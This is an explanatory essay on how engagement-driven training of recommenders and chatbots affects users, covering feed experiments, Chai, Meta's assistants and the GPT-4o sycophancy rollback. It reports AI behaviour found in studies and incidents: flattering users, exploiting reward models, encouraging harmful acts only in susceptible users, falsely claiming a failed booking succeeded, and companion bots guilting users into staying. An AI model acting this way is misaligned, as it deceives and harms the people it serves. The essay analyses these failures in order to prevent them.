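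Liu and colleagues tested people instead of bots. They built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited almost 9,000 participants for four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, people chose up to five videos from suggestions the researchers controlled. One version suggested three videos from the same side as the last one watched and one from the other side, while a balanced version suggested two of each. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

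The slanted suggestions changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The first video did affect people with moderate views, so the surveys could detect at least some changes of opinion. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. The experiments are evidence against rapid mass radicalization, but provide little evidence about opinions that form over years or about a small number of unusually susceptible people.

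### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

Longer experiments have changed the feeds people use every day. During the 2020 American election, researchers on a project with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. As in the project's other feed experiments, their political attitudes did not detectably change.

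This could mean that the algorithm had no effect on attitudes, or that its effect had already occurred and persisted after the algorithm was removed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test the second possibility because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could switch the algorithm on for them.

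Among these users, the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not detectably change. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, as in the Meta experiment.

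The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Among users switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts when they return to a chronological feed, so they still see posts from accounts the algorithm once suggested. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, says that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

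This is the strongest evidence here that a feed algorithm can change people as well as what they see. But changing someone's opinion about the war in Ukraine is different from changing which posts they prefer, and the researchers did not test whether the algorithm made users easier to satisfy. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from the majority who had not. X's algorithm differs from a chronological feed in many ways, so the result cannot be attributed to its training horizon.

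### When the recommender changes instead of the user

A lasting change in behavior doesn't prove that people's tastes have changed, because the recommender is learning too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

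Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and total use by 2.18%, compared with a randomly chosen control group. Use stayed higher for weeks afterward. Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. It had little data on this interest because it rarely showed them such videos. Their response to the reminder revealed the interest, and the recommender then began to show them more celebrity videos.

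On this account, the users' tastes stayed the same and the system's knowledge of them improved. Luo and colleagues support this explanation with changes in the mix of videos people were shown and with differences between users who had seen more or less of this content before. A reminder could also have given some people a new interest in a celebrity, and usage data alone cannot fully rule this out. The experiment still shows why researchers can't assume that people's preferences changed when they watch more after a campaign, since a different feed may lead them to watch more even if their tastes are the same.

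Netflix's largest recent experiment raises the same question. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups drawn from 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix made during the period. The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly toward the rest of the top half, and viewing shifted the same way. Total hours rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles people played rose by 1.2%. The least popular half of the catalog gained very little.

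Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which each person's tastes are fixed and a better recommender needs less data to find a good match. Hits are easy to recommend because so many people have watched them, while the least popular titles have too little data and too small an audience. The results fit this explanation, since subscribers played a larger share of titles from recommendations, and the titles they played were about as good on average as before, judged by viewing time and thumbs ratings.

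However, the experiment could not distinguish a change in tastes from the effect of new options, because the two groups had different recommendations until the end. It also did not isolate the effect of a longer horizon, because the improvements included new model designs, new inputs and different weights on plays and ratings. It does show that a recommender can broaden viewing and raise engagement together, which is some evidence against the view that more engagement requires narrowing people's tastes.

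### The missing test of the horizon

No public study appears to isolate the effect of a longer horizon on what real users want. The YouTube audits and the feed experiments tested whole recommenders or changed what they suggested. The closest live comparison is probably Pinterest's test of its session-level policy, but Pinterest measured saves and viewing, not changes in what people wanted. Newer work also measures behavior. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that rewarding a recommender for later behavior, including how far people go from one post to the next, raised engagement and retention. People may have come back because the recommendations suited them better or because their tastes had shifted toward what the system recommended.

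A platform could test whether long-horizon recommenders change what people want by giving two groups recommenders with the same model, data and type of reward, but crediting one for the next click and the other for outcomes over several weeks. After a few months, the platform would show both groups the same selection of videos, chosen without using anyone's history. Google's ads team used similar logic to measure ads blindness. The selection couldn't be personalized because, as the sleep campaign showed, a personalized recommender may have learned different things about two people with similar tastes.

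If the groups then chose differently, the longer horizon would have changed the users as well as their feeds. The platform could ask users what they wanted to see more of, and repeat the test after several weeks without personalized recommendations. A difference that faded would suggest a habit, while a lasting one that users endorsed would be better evidence of a changed preference. Outside researchers can't run this test on their own, because only the platform can change the horizon its recommender is trained on.

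## What the platforms' record implies for chatbots

Chatbot makers can collect close equivalents of the signals recommenders use. A thumbs-up resembles a like, conversation length resembles watch time, a chat rating resembles a satisfaction survey, and next-day use is a return visit. A company can train its model on these signals, use them to decide whether to launch a new version, or only monitor them.

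Most of the public information comes from three companies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the Chai app, where people chat with friends, mentors and fictional characters played by a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained an assistant partly on users' heart reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI trains and tests updates to ChatGPT.

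| Chatbot signal | Platform equivalent | Training | Launch decisions and tests | Monitoring and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Like | A reward in an OpenAI update that the company withdrew, and in a Meta experiment | A/B tests at OpenAI | |
| Conversation length | Watch time | Chai picks replies likely to get an answer; Meta picks training examples this way | A/B tests at Chai; amount of use at Meta | OpenAI says it does not judge success by time spent |
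| Ratings and comparisons | Survey | Chai tried star ratings; Meta relies mainly on paid annotators | Side-by-side comparisons at OpenAI | |
| Use on later days | Return visit | No published case | A/B tests at Chai and Meta, and at OpenAI according to employees | OpenAI tracks daily, weekly and monthly use |

No chatbot maker appears to have described training directly on return visits, as Kuaishou does for its video feed. Han and colleagues caution that retention is much harder to model than reactions to a message, and they used retention only to choose which reaction to train on. Some research credits replies for what happens later in a conversation. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) explores how a conversation could continue after each reply, then trains the model to prefer replies that lead to more engagement.

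### Longer chats and return visits at Chai

Chai's system drafted four replies to each message, a second model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Chai trained the scoring model on millions of past replies, each labeled by what the user did next. In the best case, the system raised average conversation length by 70%.

Such a large increase doesn't require much better replies, because small improvements compound. If every reply has the same chance p of getting another message, the average number of user messages is

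**length = 1 / (1 − p)**

Raising p from 0.95 to 0.96 lengthens the average conversation from 20 messages to 25.

Chai also ran a 30-day test with new users. It compared three scoring models with a version that had none:

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
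| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative changes, with margins of about 4.5 points. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, about 13% would have been active with the best version.

The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Asking for a different reply suggests that the first one was poor, much like tapping "not interested" on a video. Avoiding such replies brought more people back, though it barely lengthened their chats. This fits the evidence from recommenders that quality signals can raise retention. But Chai aimed to entertain people and keep them engaged, and the test did not measure whether they were better off.

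Chai had the same trouble with ratings as the video platforms. It asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Predicting which replies would get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, but avoiding replies likely to get one star lengthened conversations by about 9%.

On Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, the tenth of users with the longest sessions also had fewer sessions, while those with the most sessions had shorter ones, according to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024). On the recommender platform in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, by contrast, people returned about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions of over 20 minutes than after shorter ones. Both results are correlations, but they are a reason not to assume that a proxy that works for a video feed will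 also work for a chatbot.

### Hearts, thumbs and flattery at Meta

Users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a model to predict hearts and checked it against ten earlier versions of the assistant. The model's average prediction for each version correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts that version received.

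Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to attract hearts. When the researchers added the prediction to the assistant's rewards for helpfulness and safety, hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight and 28% with a larger one. The assistant's tone became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, it repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often use a heart to close a conversation. The prediction had been a very accurate proxy, but it became less accurate once Meta trained the assistant to maximize it. Netflix's analysts face the same risk with proxies for retention.

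Nie and colleagues decided against using such predictions as a direct reward. They had noticed that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, but seldom give one to a clarifying question. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups would therefore flatter more and ask fewer of these questions. Their main reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. They used predictions of thumbs-ups and of whether the user would continue the chat only to help select training examples.

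The aim was still engagement, and seven of eight new versions increased it in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in the amount of use per active user. Recommender teams count gains a hundredth that size as successes. Some of the difference may come from the novelty of the product, but it also suggests that changing a chatbot's behavior can affect engagement far more than reordering the items in a mature feed.

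The twelfth version failed, with use falling by 2.9% in the live test. A reward model based on users' conversations had given its replies higher scores than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A reward model based on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

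### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was much more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

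According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its other tests did not catch it. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the user data. Thumbs ratings had been used both to reward the model in training and to judge whether the training had worked, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

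In its first explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That suggests a longer horizon would have helped. But users were also more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version, according to four employees cited in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). If the employees are right, return visits favored the worse version, just as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did. A short A/B test cannot show whether people would have tired of the flattery after several months.

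The March version that OpenAI restored had problems too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and that version was one of them. An A/B test against the current version can miss a change that builds up over several updates. If each of five updates makes a chatbot three percentage points more likely to agree with a user who is wrong, each increase might seem too small to matter, but together they add 15 points.

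### OpenAI's stated goals and its use of return visits

In August 2025, OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success, writing that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked." The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it had changed how it used feedback. It defended tracking return visits, arguing that people come back to something useful. It also argued that people who get real help will subscribe for the long term.

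The reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries shows how much "paying attention" to return visits can involve. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

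These accounts are compatible, since OpenAI never said it ignored return visits. But its public statement could mean anything from managers monitoring return visits to managers using them as a target when deciding what to launch. The reporting, which relies partly on anonymous employees, suggests that return visits influenced launches and company goals. It does not say that OpenAI trained its models on them.

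Growth has remained important to OpenAI. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents more frequent use, for a wider range of tasks, as a sign of progress. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported in August that the company had passed 1 billion active users after missing a goal of reaching that number early in the year. Frequent use for many tasks is better evidence of usefulness than frequent use alone, but neither shows how people fared after acting on the answers.

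### A model that learned whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some approved when it encouraged them.

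Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. An example with invented approval rates shows why training favors this:

| Behavior | Approval from most users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
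| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting the susceptible users gives the highest average approval. An A/B test against the honest version would show approval rising by one percentage point, but not where the gain came from. If 2% of a billion users are susceptible, that is 20 million people.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. In another setting, an error prevented the chatbot from completing a booking, and it learned to tell users that it had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking.

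The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't show how common such behavior would be in a real product. The background given for susceptible users usually hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, though the result held without this hint. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users reward harm, which seems plausible after the GPT-4o episode.

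Most of the training used a horizon of only one or two messages. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. The experiment therefore shows that a short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation. It leaves open whether a longer one would make it worse, as the argument about recommenders and changing preferences would lead us to expect.

### Why chatbots could be worse than feeds

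A recommender can only choose among things that someone has made. When Facebook's score for meaningful social interactions rewarded arguments, publishers and political parties had to notice and change what they posted, and some complained to the company. A chatbot writes its own replies, so training can produce a flattering reply and reward it in the same step, with no publisher involved who might object.

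A chatbot also adjusts to each message. In one conversation it can learn that someone is lonely, recently divorced or convinced they have made a great discovery, while a feed has to learn from behavior such as skipping a video. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, it was over 50% longer.

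These correlations come from an unusual group, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to send such messages. But a system like Chai's, which scores replies by whether the user keeps talking, learns from this kind of correlation. It would tend to favor romantic replies and claims of sentience even if they did not cause the longer conversations.

Video feeds can bring people back through habit or fear of missing out, but companion chatbots can also make them feel guilty for leaving, which a feed rarely does. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said they felt responsible for their companion's emotional well-being and under pressure to stay or come back. One user's companion constantly asked for reassurance that she loved it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of five large companion platforms that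 found manipulative messages on all of them when users tried to leave. In an experiment, these tactics significantly increased engagement.

Return visits could also rise because the alternatives have become less appealing. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) cites longitudinal experiments in which sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with real social contact and less likely to seek advice from close friends and family. In the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, this would lower W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The user would return more often even if the chatbot had not improved, and the visits would look like a careful choice.

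### Why chatbots could be easier to keep honest

Many people bring chatbots work that someone can check, such as code that runs or fails, or a calculation that is right or wrong. Developers can train a chatbot on these results without relying on whether the user enjoyed the conversation. YouTube has no similar test of whether a video was worth watching. This advantage disappears when the user can't see what happened, as with the failed booking, and it hardly applies to advice about a marriage.

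A company can also reward a chatbot for being useful across several sessions without rewarding it for return visits. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains an assistant to write notes after each session about how the user likes to work. Another model checks whether the notes cover the preferences the user insisted on and contain nothing invented. This rewards long-term usefulness, because the notes matter only in later sessions, but the assistant gets no reward for making the user come back. The training uses simulated users, so the method still needs testing with real ones.

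Replies are easier to audit than feeds. A company can give the old and new versions of a chatbot the same conversation and compare their replies, but it cannot put the same person through the same month with two different recommenders. But auditors have to choose the right conversations. Williams and colleagues found that another language model could recognize openly harmful replies in conversations like those used in training, though it sometimes missed subtler manipulation. General benchmarks were much less useful because they seldom included the kinds of users the model had learned to target.

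### Subscriptions and advertising

A flat monthly subscription gives a chatbot maker some reason to answer questions in fewer messages, because extra messages bring in no more revenue and use computing power the company has to pay for. But people also subscribe to companions they feel attached to. When Replika, a companion app, began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. Their willingness to pay was weak evidence that the app was good for them.

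Advertising weakens companies' incentive to keep chatbot conversations short. If a chatbot shows an ad with every message, a question that takes three messages to answer earns three times as much as one answered in a single message. Bing's revenue similarly rose when a bug made its search results worse. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that putting ads in AI assistants strengthens companies' motive to maximize engagement, and that chatbots may end up manipulating people into staying longer.

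Companies with an incentive to sell ads can still put the product first. Google showed fewer search ads after measuring how poor ads taught people to ignore ads. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and delayed OpenAI's advertising plans so the company could focus on improving ChatGPT. No public experiment appears to compare the same chatbot with and without advertising goals, so the effect of those goals on its replies remains a prediction.

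### Lessons from particular cases

Chatbot makers should keep some measures out of training so that they can use them to check the result. Google tested its satisfaction-based reward against likes, dislikes and dismissals, which it had kept out of training, whereas OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train and to test its April 2025 update. A company that trains on these ratings could reserve expert reviews and delayed surveys for testing. Even a reserved measure will become less reliable if managers use it to choose among hundreds of versions, so they would need to replace it from time to time.

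Some tests should last much longer than a week. Facebook needed a year to see the benefit of sending fewer notifications, but the tests of Meta's AI characters lasted seven days. Long tests are harder to run on chatbots, because a group that kept a year-old model would miss large improvements in ability, which would obscure any effect of flattery. A better holdout group would receive each new model trained without user feedback. Comparing this group with other users would show the feedback's effects over a year, including those that appear only when several updates combine.

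Surveys should come after people have had time to act on what the chatbot told them. Ratings collected right after a YouTube video miss later regret, and a chatbot's advice may take weeks to prove good or bad. Immediate ratings may also reward sycophancy. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes research in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair their relationships while raising their trust in the AI. A company could later ask users whether they had the difficult conversation and how it went, or whether the code still works. Delayed surveys would not be enough for someone who has come to believe a delusion and is still grateful for it, so the company would also need human evaluators, as YouTube does for misleading videos.

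Companies also need to break down averages by how heavily people use the product. One of Kuaishou's retention methods had a much larger effect on less active users than on users overall. With chatbots, the heaviest users are the group to watch. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The version of the chatbot that people were randomly assigned made no significant difference, so lonely people may have used it more, rather than becoming lonely because of it.

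A company could investigate this by grouping users by their activity before an A/B test and comparing outcomes within each group. Grouping them by activity during the test would be misleading, because the new version may change who becomes a heavy user. Meta's measure of AI character use has this weakness, since it leaves out anyone who did not use the characters during the test.

The largest chatbots have enough users for companies to study even rare harms. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised that rate by a tenth, to 0.077%, average ratings and return visits would hardly change, but another 56,000 people would be affected. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in an experiment, OpenAI would need about 2.4 million people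 in each group, or 0.3% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. It would also need a reliable way to recognize such conversations, and would have to check for them before deciding whether to launch the update.
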